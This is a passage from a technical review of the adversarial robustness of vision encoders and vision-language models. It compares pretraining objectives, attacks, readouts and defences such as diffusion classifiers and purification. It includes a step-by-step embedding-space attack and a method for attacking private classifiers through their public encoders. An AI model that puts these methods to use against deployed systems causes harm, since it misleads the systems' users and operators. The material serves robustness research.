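To show the unconstrained directions, Croce and colleagues changed a grey picture until its CLIP features matched those of a chosen photograph. The similarity averaged 0.99, but the results looked like noise to a person. In DINO's features, the same pictures had a similarity of only 0.07 to the photographs. The unconstrained directions therefore seem to differ between encoders, which fits the poor transfer of attacks between objectives. The changes were far larger than 4/255, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure robustness.

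Deep networks are not linear, so the figure of 310 is not a prediction for any of them. Near a given image, the ratio depends on how the gradient is spread over the pixel values, and ranges from 1, when a single value matters, to 388, when all matter equally. If only 1% of the values had any influence and their weights were normally distributed, the ratio would be about 31. An objective could therefore make an encoder harder to attack by concentrating its gradient, by shrinking it, or by widening the lead of the correct class. The argument shows that ordinary losses do not encourage robustness, but not that they prevent it.

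Robust weights exist for these architectures. Two epochs of adversarial fine-tuning raised the CLIP ViT-B/16's score on the two-choice task from 0.0% to 71.5% under the same attack. Ordinary training could have found such weights, but its loss does not favor them. None of the four papers in the table tested DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. Their recipes add more terms to the loss, but each term is also an average, so if the same mechanism holds, they should also fail at 4/255. An attack on the public weights would quickly test this.

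## Whether captioning or generative training helps

Among ordinary pretraining objectives, generative training is the best remaining candidate for producing robustness. A contrastive encoder can match a photograph to its caption from a single cue. If only one caption in the batch mentions a dog, even a faint sign of a dog is enough. A model that has to write "a beagle asleep on a red sofa", or redraw the picture, must also account for the sofa and its colour. An attacker who overwrites one cue would leave the others in place, so the model's output might still be correct.

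People apply this argument to three different systems. CapPa, CoCa and AIMv2 are encoders trained by captioning, so their features come at least partly from helping a decoder predict text. LLaVA also writes text, but it does so by passing the features of a contrastive encoder to a language model. A generative classifier works the other way round. It estimates how likely the image is under each label, and picks the label that makes the image most likely:

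$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{c}P(x\mid c)\,P(c)}$$

The argument that training improves robustness is much stronger for generative classifiers than for captioners. Like a standard classifier, a captioner estimates the probability of a label given the image, except that the label is a longer piece of text. Its loss does not depend on how plausible the image is. A generative classifier compares how plausible the image is under each label. A faint adversarial pattern makes the image less plausible under every label, and if it does so about equally, the ranking of the labels stays the same. To change the ranking, an attacker has to make an image of a dog more plausible as a cat than as a dog, which in an ideal model should require making it look like a cat.

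MAE, which reconstructs masked image patches, was the least robust of the five networks that Huang and colleagues compared, so training an encoder to reconstruct pixels does not by itself make it robust.

### Encoders trained by captioning

Nobody seems to have published a white-box attack on CapPa, CoCa or AIMv2, or compared their robustness with that of a contrastive encoder trained on the same data. Tschannen and colleagues trained CapPa alongside a contrastive model with matched data, compute and size, so this comparison would take little extra compute. Anyone with both checkpoints could fit the same linear probe to each and run AutoAttack at 0.25/255, 1/255 and 4/255.

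The indirect evidence gives little reason to expect captioning training to improve robustness. The captioning loss is an average, like the losses used to train the encoders that have already proved vulnerable. Current language models that accept images also provide some evidence, because their developers often keep training the vision encoder while they train the whole system to write text. The encoder therefore gets some captioning training in addition to its original training.

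In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) attacked models of this kind, including the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, without using their weights. They computed perturbations on two CLIP-type encoders and a DINOv2, aiming to make the victim describe one picture as if it were another. An existing attack succeeded 61.6% of the time after 300 steps from a random start, and 63.4% after 50 steps when a trained network supplied the starting perturbation. An attacker with the victim's weights should do at least as well, so training on text prediction evidently has not made these systems safe. But we can't tell from this result whether that training made their encoders slightly more or less robust, because nobody tested the same encoders before it.

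### Contrastive encoders connected to a language model

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5 with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions about photographs from VQAv2. They attacked both with PGD and report these percentages of correct answers:

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 | Drop | Llama 3.2 Vision | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
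| No attack | 87.4 | | 42.8 | |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 7.0 | 36.2 | 6.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 8.4 | 33.0 | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 10.6 | 36.2 | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 31.4 | 10.2 |

Llama's last drop is measured from 41.6% because that run used a different sample of questions. Its largest drop, 10.4 points, came at 4/255. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama is the more robust of the two by this measure, particularly at large budgets, and suggest that its adapter and larger training set may be responsible.

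The attack was too weak to support this conclusion. With a perturbation limit of 255/255, an attacker can replace the photograph with any other picture, yet LLaVA still answered more than half the questions correctly. Llama did better at 128/255 than at 2/255. At 2/255 the attack took five steps of half a pixel level each, so it could barely move a pixel value to the limit. The attack loss, as Fox and colleagues write it, depends on the image and the question but not on a correct answer, so the attack may not have directly targeted the correct answer.

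LLaVA performs much worse under stronger attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced its VQAv2 score to zero at 4/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that the CLIP-based version "almost completely fails" at 8/255, where Fox and colleagues measured 79.0%.

Even a strong attack would not have isolated the effect of the pretraining objective, because LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision differ in other ways, any of which could affect the result. LLaVA uses CLIP's ViT-L/14, a simple projection layer and a 13-billion-parameter language model. Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger ViT-H/14, an adapter that feeds image features into many layers of an 8-billion-parameter language model, and billions more training pairs. Meta also kept updating the encoder while it trained the adapter.

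The gap in ordinary accuracy also makes the drops hard to compare. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on VQAv2, and Fox and colleagues think their 42.8% mostly reflects how they formatted prompts and prepared images. A model that already gets most questions wrong has fewer correct answers to lose, and it may get some of those from the wording of the question alone. The ranking at small budgets reverses when the drops are measured as a share of ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its correct answers and LLaVA lost 10%.

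Google's PaliGemma, which combines a SigLIP encoder with a Gemma language model, is another test case. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked it at 3/255 with 50 steps. They pushed the encoder's features away from those of the original image, without targeting the answers, and then read what the language model wrote. The table compares PGD with SIA, which averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the image. SPICE scores how well a caption's objects, attributes and relations match those in human-written captions.

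| Task | No attack | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, SPICE score | 24.9 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions, % correct | 95.9 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| Questions with a number as answer, % correct | 72.7 | 50.3 | 32.4 |
| Other questions, % correct | 77.1 | 51.8 | 32.7 |

PaliGemma keeps much more of its performance than LLaVA did under Schlarmann and colleagues' attack, but that attack targeted the answers directly. The gap between PGD and SIA, which had the same budget and number of steps, suggests how far these figures are from the worst case. Attacking PaliGemma's answers directly would probably reduce its performance further.

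Google updated PaliGemma's SigLIP encoder along with the language model when it trained PaliGemma, so the encoder has learned from text generation as well as contrastive training. PaliGemma is therefore not a clean example of a contrastive encoder with a language model attached. Belousov and colleagues call the encoder frozen, but that describes how they used it. Even with the generative training, the encoder lost enough detail under attack to cut the caption score by three quarters.

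SigLIP on its own looks no better than CLIP. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) uses a score that clearly separates adversarially trained CLIP encoders from ordinary ones. Encoders trained with four adversarial recipes scored between 3.3 and 5.0 at a large budget. SigLIP scored between 0.08 and 0.35 at every budget, about the same as undefended CLIP. The paper warns that SigLIP also differs from the CLIP encoders in scale and training recipe.

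A language model apparently can't learn to make up for a fragile encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), an attack at 8/255 reduced the captioning score of a system with an undefended CLIP encoder from 121.3 to 1.6. Adversarially training the system with the encoder frozen left the score under attack at 1.5 and lowered the score on ordinary images to 82.7.

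### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models are the most successful generative classifiers under attack. During training, a developer adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image and teaches a network to predict that noise from the noisy result. Some of these networks also take a label $y$ as input. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned such a network into a classifier. They add noise to the test image $x$ at many strengths $t$, predict the noise under each possible label, and compare the errors:

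$$P(y\mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-L(x,y)}}{\sum_c e^{-L(x,c)}}, \qquad L(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise strength. The loss $L$ stands in for $-\log P(x\mid y)$, because training a diffusion model minimises an upper bound on it. If the loss were 40 for "cat", 42 for "dog" and 45 for "ship", the classifier would give "cat" a probability of about 88%.

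Classifying an image this way takes one pass through the network for every combination of label and noise strength, or a million passes with 1,000 of each. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of passes by training a version that handles all labels at once. They also added a cleaning step before classification, which they call likelihood maximisation. It changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 to lower the diffusion loss, computed without a label, so that the image becomes more likely under the model.

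They tested 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, adapting its gradients where a defence required it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Classifier | No attack | 8/255 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC, an older diffusion-type classifier | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HybViT, a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier | 95.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JEM, an energy-based generative classifier | 92.9 | 8.2 | 26.4 |
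| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 |
| Cleaning step, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Cleaning step, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 |

The plain diffusion classifier is still 35.9% accurate at twice the 4/255 budget, where chance is 10%. If the attack was as strong as it appears, the classifier is meaningfully robust without adversarial training, which no ordinary encoder has achieved on ImageNet.

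However, choosing the label under which the image is most likely does not by itself make a classifier robust. SBGC also does this, using a diffusion-type model and Bayes' rule, yet it scores zero. Unlike SBGC, the diffusion classifier averages its errors over many noisy copies of the image, and strong noise can drown out a small perturbation. When Chen and colleagues used fewer noise strengths, robust accuracy fell considerably but ordinary accuracy hardly changed, which fits this explanation.

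A follow-up, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), gives the explanation some theoretical support. It derives a limit on how quickly the classifier's output can change as the image changes. It also combines the classifier with randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. This can certify, with high probability, that no perturbation shorter than a calculated length will change the answer, so the guarantee does not depend on finding the best attack.

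Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing. They show that an ideal diffusion model would make a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at 8/255. But their ideal model fits both the training and test images perfectly, and the resulting classifier favours the label whose known examples lie closest to the input. At 8/255, an attacked CIFAR image is within a Euclidean distance of 1.7 from its original, which the ideal model already has with the correct label, so the perfect score is unsurprising. A real model has to recognise images it has never seen, and their trained model scored 35.9%.

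Most of the improvement from 35.9% to 75.7% comes from cleaning the image before classification, which gets 71.7% even with an ordinary classifier. The cleaning is also the hardest part of the system to attack properly. An exact gradient through it requires second derivatives, which Chen and colleagues had enough memory to compute only for a version with one cleaning step. They tested the full five-step version using approximate gradients that treat the cleaning as if it left the image unchanged. With one step, the exact and approximate gradients gave nearly the same result (69.5% and 69.9%), which is reassuring, but approximation errors could grow over five steps. The full system leads the adversarially trained network by 4.8 points, and each of their scores has a standard error of about two points.

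Another result from the same paper looks like a failed attack. StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly, left the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy at 93.55%, the same as without an attack.

### Attacks that handle randomness and long chains of gradients

Later work on DiffPure, a related defence, gives more reason for caution about the cleaning step. DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model over many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its developers reported 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

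DiffPure is hard to attack for two practical reasons. A white-box attacker needs a gradient through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. The defence also draws new noise each time, so a gradient computed for one draw may point the wrong way for the next. The original evaluation saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient with a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questions this choice because the gradient's accuracy depends on the solver's.

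Both problems have straightforward remedies. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest as needed, so the gradient is exact. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws, so each step targets the defence's typical behaviour. Using both remedies and 200 steps of PGD, Chen and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%. In a separate evaluation, *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure's accuracy at 45.83%, compared with 51.13% under the best earlier practice, and found that more steps or more averaging did not strengthen the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found that DiffPure and a similar defence, GDMP, do worse under exact, averaged gradients than their developers had claimed.

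Other papers changed the attack's goal as well as its gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps to distort the reconstruction before it reaches the classifier. DiffBreak concentrates its changes in low frequencies, which are hard for denoisers to remove. In tests reported in *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result isn't comparable with the others because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks, not how much each pixel value changes.

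These attacks are a smaller threat to the plain diffusion classifier. Its gradient is a sum over noise strengths, with no long chain of denoising steps, and it barely changes between random draws (the average cosine similarity is about 0.98). Chen and colleagues also found that attacks on DiffPure left a trace of the perturbation that fooled the ordinary classifier used afterwards, but did not make the diffusion model draw an object of another class. The diffusion classifier has no separate classifier to fool. Nobody seems to have published an attack that lowers the diffusion classifier's 35.9%, but few people may have tried.

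*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports a much higher figure, about 80% under AutoAttack, for another diffusion classifier, built from the image generator Stable Diffusion. But this test was weaker because it used attacked images made with a ResNet-50, so it measured whether the attack transfers to the diffusion classifier.

### Diffusion features with an ordinary readout

A diffusion classifier compares the model's prediction errors under every label, so its robustness may not carry over to an ordinary readout, which uses one set of features once. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tested whether any does. They took diffusion models trained without labels, added noise to each image at a chosen strength, extracted features from one block of the frozen network, and trained a linear layer or a small attention head on them.

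They conclude that the features are robust. Their CIFAR-10 results are less clear:

| Readout | Noise strength $t$ | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, block 8 | 10 | 81 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 4 |
| Linear, block 8 | 30 | 77 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 5 |
| Attention, block 8 | 50 | 81 | 34.1 | 33.4 | 46 |
| Attention, block 8 | 90 | 73 | 39.4 | 44.4 | 56 |

Under AutoAttack, accuracy is 4% to 5% with a linear readout, below the 10% expected from guessing, and 46% to 56% with the attention heads. The attention-head figures can't be worst-case accuracies for the same test, because AutoAttack includes APGD and should never leave a higher accuracy than APGD alone. Here it leaves about 12 points more in both rows. One likely reason is the random noise, since an image that fools the classifier under one draw may not fool it under another. The round numbers also suggest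 that AutoAttack ran on only about 100 images. Yagoda and colleagues do not give the budgets, and unlike the attacks on DiffPure, theirs did not average gradients over the noise.

The noise itself may provide much of the protection. In a separate set of PGD results, the attention head kept 2% accuracy at $t=10$, 25% at $t=30$ and 39% at $t=90$, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 88% to 73%. With the usual schedule for this diffusion model, those settings add noise with a standard deviation of roughly 6, 14 and 39 pixel levels. The same network produces the features at each setting, so the changes reflect how much noise the input contains and how well the network handles it. To test whether diffusion training contributes anything beyond the noise, one could add the same noise to the input of a DINOv2 or CLIP encoder, train a head on the noisy features, and attack both systems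 with averaged gradients.

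## Whether the ranking holds across readouts and tasks

All the accuracy figures so far belong to an encoder and a readout together, so a ranking of encoders could partly be a ranking of readouts. For a linear readout, the earlier estimate of the smallest budget that lets a rival class $c$ overtake the correct class $y$ becomes

$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{(w_y-w_c)\cdot f(x)}{\lVert J^\top (w_y-w_c)\rVert_1}$$

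Here $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel value. Two linear probes on the same frozen encoder share $J$ but weight the features differently, so one may rely on features that an attacker can barely change while the other relies on ones that are easy to change. Fine-tuning also changes $J$, so a ranking should carry over better from one linear probe to another than from a linear probe to a fine-tuned network.

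### From ImageNet to nine other datasets

Çağatan and colleagues tested their eight ResNet-50s on nine smaller classification datasets, including aircraft, cars, flowers, pets and CIFAR-10. They trained a linear probe on each frozen encoder, separately fine-tuned each encoder, and attacked both versions. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each network lost, calculated from their averages over per-image attacks.

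| Encoder | ImageNet, linear layer | Nine datasets, linear probe | Nine datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 53.5 | 57.6 | 50.0 |
| VICReg | 53.5 | 57.2 | 49.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 45.1 |
| BYOL | 55.9 | 59.2 | 46.5 |
| Supervised | 58.8 | 63.2 | 46.8 |
| SimCLR | 61.3 | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| SwAV | 63.0 | 63.5 | 48.8 |
| DINO | 63.8 | 62.2 | 50.0 |

They compared the columns with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If $d_i$ is the number of places encoder $i$ moves between two rankings of $n$ encoders, then

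$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 0.79 between ImageNet and the linear probes (the squared rank changes sum to 18) and 0.12 between ImageNet and the fine-tuned networks (they sum to 74). Çağatan and colleagues conclude that an encoder's vulnerability on ImageNet predicts its vulnerability with a probe on a new dataset, and that fine-tuning largely changes its vulnerability to per-image attacks.

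The correlation of 0.12 is less reliable than it looks. Barlow Twins falls from first place to seventh, which accounts for 36 of the 74 in summed squared rank differences, and VICReg contributes another 9. The two encoders have nearly identical per-image results on ImageNet, so they may not be independent evidence. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.83 after fine-tuning and 0.71 with probes. Five of the eight fine-tuned networks also lie within 2.5 points of each other, so small errors could reorder them.

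The fine-tuned averages are also hard to check. For at least four datasets, the supplement lists the same per-image results for the fine-tuned networks as for the aircraft probes, and the averages below those rows do not match them.

Under universal perturbations, the ranking carries over for both readouts, with a correlation of 0.83 for probes and 0.88 after fine-tuning. Çağatan and colleagues infer that pretraining determines vulnerability to universal perturbations more strongly than vulnerability to per-image attacks.

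### A complete reversal on CIFAR-10

Averaging over nine datasets hides larger changes within each one. On CIFAR-10, under one step of FGSM at what is almost certainly 0.25/255, the most and least robust of the eight encoders trade places:

| Readout | Encoder | No attack | FGSM | Place among eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Supervised | 91.4 | 42.8 | 1st |
| Linear probe | SwAV | 93.9 | 19.4 | 8th |
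| Fine-tuned | Supervised | 96.2 | 62.3 | 8th |
| Fine-tuned | SwAV | 96.8 | 79.9 | 1st |

The effect of labels on robustness depends on the readout. Of the same two pretrained checkpoints, the one trained with labels is 23 points more robust when tested with probes but 18 points less robust after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning does not always favour the self-supervised encoder either. Of the networks tested on the aircraft images, the supervised one loses the largest share of its accuracy with a probe (78%) but the smallest after fine-tuning (47%). Both figures are averages over per-image attacks.

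FGSM is unreliable here, since raising its budget to 1/255 *increased* the accuracy of all seven probed self-supervised encoders on CIFAR-10. Twenty steps of PGD at 0.25/255 do confirm the probe half of the reversal, leaving the supervised network with 36.9% accuracy and SwAV with 21.0%. The fine-tuned half has not been confirmed this way. At 1/255, PGD reduces every probed network's accuracy to at most 0.03%, which is too low to rank them.

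Çağatan and colleagues looked for the cause in the readout by measuring how much more FGSM changed the class scores than the features, in both direction and size. Across the eight encoders, the two ratios account for 56% to 85% of the variation in lost accuracy with linear layers, depending on the dataset, but only 5% to 52% after fine-tuning. With only eight data points, two predictors unrelated to lost accuracy would account for about 29% on average, so the result for linear layers is suggestive and the result for fine-tuned networks is almost no evidence.

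### Comparing CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE

Researchers often test each encoder with the readout that suits it: text matching for CLIP, a linear probe for DINOv2 and fine-tuning for MAE. Each encoder is then tested with only one readout, and no two encoders share a readout, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the encoder from that of the readout.

In the ResNet results, moving from probes to fine-tuning reduced the average loss of accuracy from 60% to 49%, a larger difference than the roughly seven points between the best and worst encoders with probes. If the readout has a similar effect on other encoders, a fine-tuned MAE could look more robust than a probed DINOv2 even when the two are equally vulnerable. Nobody has measured the difference between text matching and a probe in these experiments, so CLIP's place in the ranking is even less certain.

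Using a linear probe for all three encoders would be fairer, and fine-tuning all three would answer a different but equally sensible question. Neither comparison is perfectly neutral. For example, MAE's frozen features are poorly suited to a linear probe, so its classification margins may be smaller before any attack.

### Segmentation and detection

The encoders differ even less when outlining objects and finding people, tasks that require more elaborate readouts. On PASCAL VOC, Çağatan and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a DeepLabV3+ segmentation network on top. Measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU), or how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, the eight systems scored 74 to 78 without an attack and 16.5 to 20.5 on average over seven attacks, a loss of 73% to 78%. On CityScapes street scenes, they lost 74% to 84%.

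Over half of each system's average mIoU under attack comes from a single weak attack, Asma, which leaves all eight systems at about 70 or more. Another attack, DAG, leaves them all at 0.04 or less.

For person detection, each frozen encoder fed a Faster R-CNN detector. Under attack, the systems lost 75% to 85% of their mean average precision, a score that rises with the people found and falls with false alarms. DINO, one of the weakest encoders under per-image attacks on ImageNet, had the highest average under attack, at 22.1. VICReg, which shared the lead in segmentation, came second to last at 14.0. But most of this spread comes from BIM, an attack that applies FGSM repeatedly. It left DINO with 54.9 and SimCLR with 6.8. Without BIM, all eight averages lie between about 14 and 18.

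Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly target the segmentation module, which would explain why the choice of encoder hardly matters. A simpler possibility is that every encoder is fragile enough for the whole system to fail. Attacks on the features alone can help distinguish these explanations because they never use the segmentation module.

### Attacking the features directly

An embedding-space attack works as follows:

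1. Pass the original image $x$ through the encoder and store its features $f(x)$.
2. Add a little random noise to the image, within the budget.
3. Compute the features of the altered image $x'$ and measure how far they have moved.
4. Change every pixel value slightly in the direction that moves the features further, then clip the result to the budget.
5. Repeat the last two steps, and give the final image to whatever system uses the encoder.

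The noise matters because without it the attack starts at $x'=x$, where the distance between features is at its minimum and the gradient gives no direction. Pulfer and colleagues' published algorithm starts from the unaltered image, so their working code presumably adds noise or gets its first step from rounding errors.

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, maximise the first loss below. Pulfer and colleagues minimise the second, a cosine similarity:

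$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cos}} = \cos\big(f(x')-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big)$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average feature vector over a set of images. Subtracting it helps because some encoders' features all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. The correction made a modest difference, lowering MAE's accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% and that of three other encoders by half a point or less.

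Neither loss contains a label or a readout. An ordinary attack needs the correct answer $y$ to push the system's output away from it. These attacks instead push the image's features away from their clean values, so the attacker can use any photograph without knowing what it shows or what the system does with it.

A vision transformer gives the attacker a choice of features. The class token summarises the whole image, and the patch tokens describe its parts. Kowalczuk and colleagues attack the class token when the task is classification and the patch tokens for segmentation and depth estimation. Pulfer and colleagues compared the options on a small DINOv2 with PASCAL VOC images:

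| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Both | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| The classifier's answer | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| The segmentation output | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Attacking the patch tokens harms each task almost as much as an attack designed for that task, but an attack on the segmentation output leaves the classifier with 40.6% accuracy. On the next larger DINOv2 model, the segmentation score was 7.5 under the patch attack and 8.9 under the segmentation attack, so the segmentation attack had not found the worst case.

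The distance an attack moves the class token is an unreliable measure of how much it reduces accuracy. In a closely matching run, attacking the class token directly lowered its cosine similarity with the unattacked token to −0.8 and accuracy to 7.5%. Attacking the patch tokens lowered the similarity only to −0.3, but accuracy fell to 0.1%. If the classifier also reads patch features, that would explain part of the difference.

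### Whether any objective resists better

Kowalczuk and colleagues put a linear layer on DINO and DINOv2 for each task, then attacked the models using 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. They ran both the embedding-space attack and a PGD attack on the task itself. STL10 is a ten-class dataset. The depth figures are errors, so higher is worse.

| Task | Encoder | No attack | Feature attack | Task attack |
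|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, accuracy (%) | DINO ViT-B/16 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| | DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 98 | 6 | 0 |
| | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 99 | 20 | 0 |
| PASCAL VOC, mIoU | DINO ViT-B/16 | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| | DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 83 | 0 | 1 |
| | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 83 | 0 | 1 |
| Depth, error | DINO ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| | DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.49 | 1.54 | 2.60 |
| | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 |

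The feature attack causes segmentation to collapse without targeting the segmentation layer, which is a single linear layer. A fragile encoder is therefore enough to explain the collapse, although DeepLabV3+ may add weaknesses of its own.

The larger DINOv2's 20% accuracy on STL10 disappears under the task attack, which suggests the other attack was poorly targeted. DINO has a smaller depth error than DINOv2 under attack, although its error is larger without one. But the two models differ in data and patch size as well as loss, so the loss may not explain this result. DINO also shows little resistance, since the attack triples its error.

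An encoder can also withstand the feature attack because it was trained to do almost exactly that. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested a DINO encoder after DeACL, a form of adversarial fine-tuning that keeps the features of attacked images close to those of the originals. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73% under the feature attack but 2% under PGD on the classifier. The fine-tuning had made it difficult to move the features far, but PGD could still move them the short distance needed to cross the boundary between two classes. High accuracy under the feature attack is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is robust, although low accuracy does show that it is vulnerable.

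Pulfer and colleagues cover more objectives. They train linear heads on ImageNet and test them on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset. They fix the average size of the change, rather than only its maximum, at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. This equals a root-mean-square change of 2.55 pixel levels, and no value changes by more than about eight. MSN, in the table, trains a student to match a teacher's features when some of the student's patches are missing.

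| Encoder (ViT-B) | No attack | Feature attack | Attack on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 85.0 | 5.4 | |
| DINOv2 | 90.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| MAE | 71.5 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| MSN | 85.8 | 9.9 | 5.1 |

MSN appears the most robust under the feature attack, but it falls below MAE when the attack targets the classifier. If an attacker uses the more damaging attack on each encoder, accuracy is at most 5.9% for MAE, 5.4% for DINO, 5.1% for MSN and 0.2% for DINOv2. These differences are small, and the 50-step attacks were probably not the strongest available, since the feature attack did more damage to DINOv2 than the attack on the classifier did. MAE nominally ranks first here but last in the fine-tuned comparison by Huang and colleagues, as one might expect if the readout matters.

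Image-text encoders are no more robust. The feature attack cut CLIP's text-matching accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, from 56.0% to 0.03%. It cut the captioning score (CIDEr) of PaliGemma, which uses a SigLIP encoder, from 131 to 16. In image retrieval with DINOv2, on the easiest queries for a set of Oxford buildings, the smallest model's score fell from 82.1 to 0.6 and the largest model's from 85.2 to 7.4. Pulfer and colleagues found smaller models easier to attack in general and attribute the larger models' greater robustness to their longer feature vectors. Without task attacks on the retrieval system, it is unclear how much of the largest model's remaining 7.4 would survive.

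### Attacking a private classifier through its public encoder

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection a company gets from keeping its classifier secret when anyone can download the encoder it is built on. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public encoders, using four fine-tuning techniques and four datasets. They then made attack images on one classifier and tried them on others built from the same encoder, in about 20,000 pairings. The attacker's classifier could share the target's dataset, its tuning method, both or neither.

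Arakelyan and colleagues also tried a "backbone attack", which applies the embedding-space attack to the public encoder alone. It beat a strong attack that queries the target system, and it often came close to a white-box attack. Query-based attacks typically need 1,000 to 100,000 queries per image, while the backbone attack needs none. They conclude that having the encoder's weights is about as useful as knowing everything else about how the developer built the classifier. Attacks using a substitute classifier trained on poor guesses about the target were generally less effective than the backbone attack.

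Their success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the classifier would have given without an attack, so it overstates the damage. This affects all attacks on a given classifier equally, so it doesn't change how they rank. The encoders are mostly older ones, such as AlexNets and ResNet-50s trained to colour grey images or solve jigsaw puzzles. DINO is the closest to current practice, and CLIP, MAE and DINOv2 are not included.

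Pulfer and colleagues' results for newer encoders are less alarming in one case. They made attack images on the public encoder and tested them on versions they had adapted to ImageNet, either with LoRA or by fine-tuning every weight. The figures are accuracies on Imagenette under the feature attack.

| Encoder | Encoder unchanged | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
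| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA offers little protection, and attack images made with the original classifier's labels work even better against it, leaving 5% to 6%. Full fine-tuning seems to stop most of the attack. Arakelyan and colleagues' headline result combines several tuning methods and comes from different encoders and attack settings, so its apparent contradiction with this finding may not be real.

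The 92.4% is not evidence of robustness either. Fine-tuning changed the weights enough for old attack images to fail, but an attacker with the new weights could compute new images. Better transfer methods might also close the gap without access to those weights. Pulfer and colleagues tested DINOv2 on images made with a different encoder, iBOT, allowing larger changes of about 6.4 levels on average. A plain feature attack left DINOv2 with 85.5% accuracy, while SIA left it with 39.2%. They did not try SIA on the fully fine-tuned networks.

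## Whether the objective or the architecture, data and recipe explains the differences

Giving every encoder the same readout does not isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, because public encoders also differ in architecture, training images, augmentations, batch size and training length. Çağatan and colleagues made several comparisons that help show how much these factors matter, using encoders that share an objective but differ in something else. Most of the figures below from these comparisons come from 20 steps of PGD at 0.25/255, where the encoders still differ clearly.

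### One objective in two architectures

Çağatan and colleagues attacked DINO and MoCo v3 as ResNet-50s, as small vision transformers with a similar number of parameters, and as ViT-Bs, which have about four times as many. These are the percentages of correct answers at 0.25/255:

| Objective | ResNet-50 | Small ViT | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
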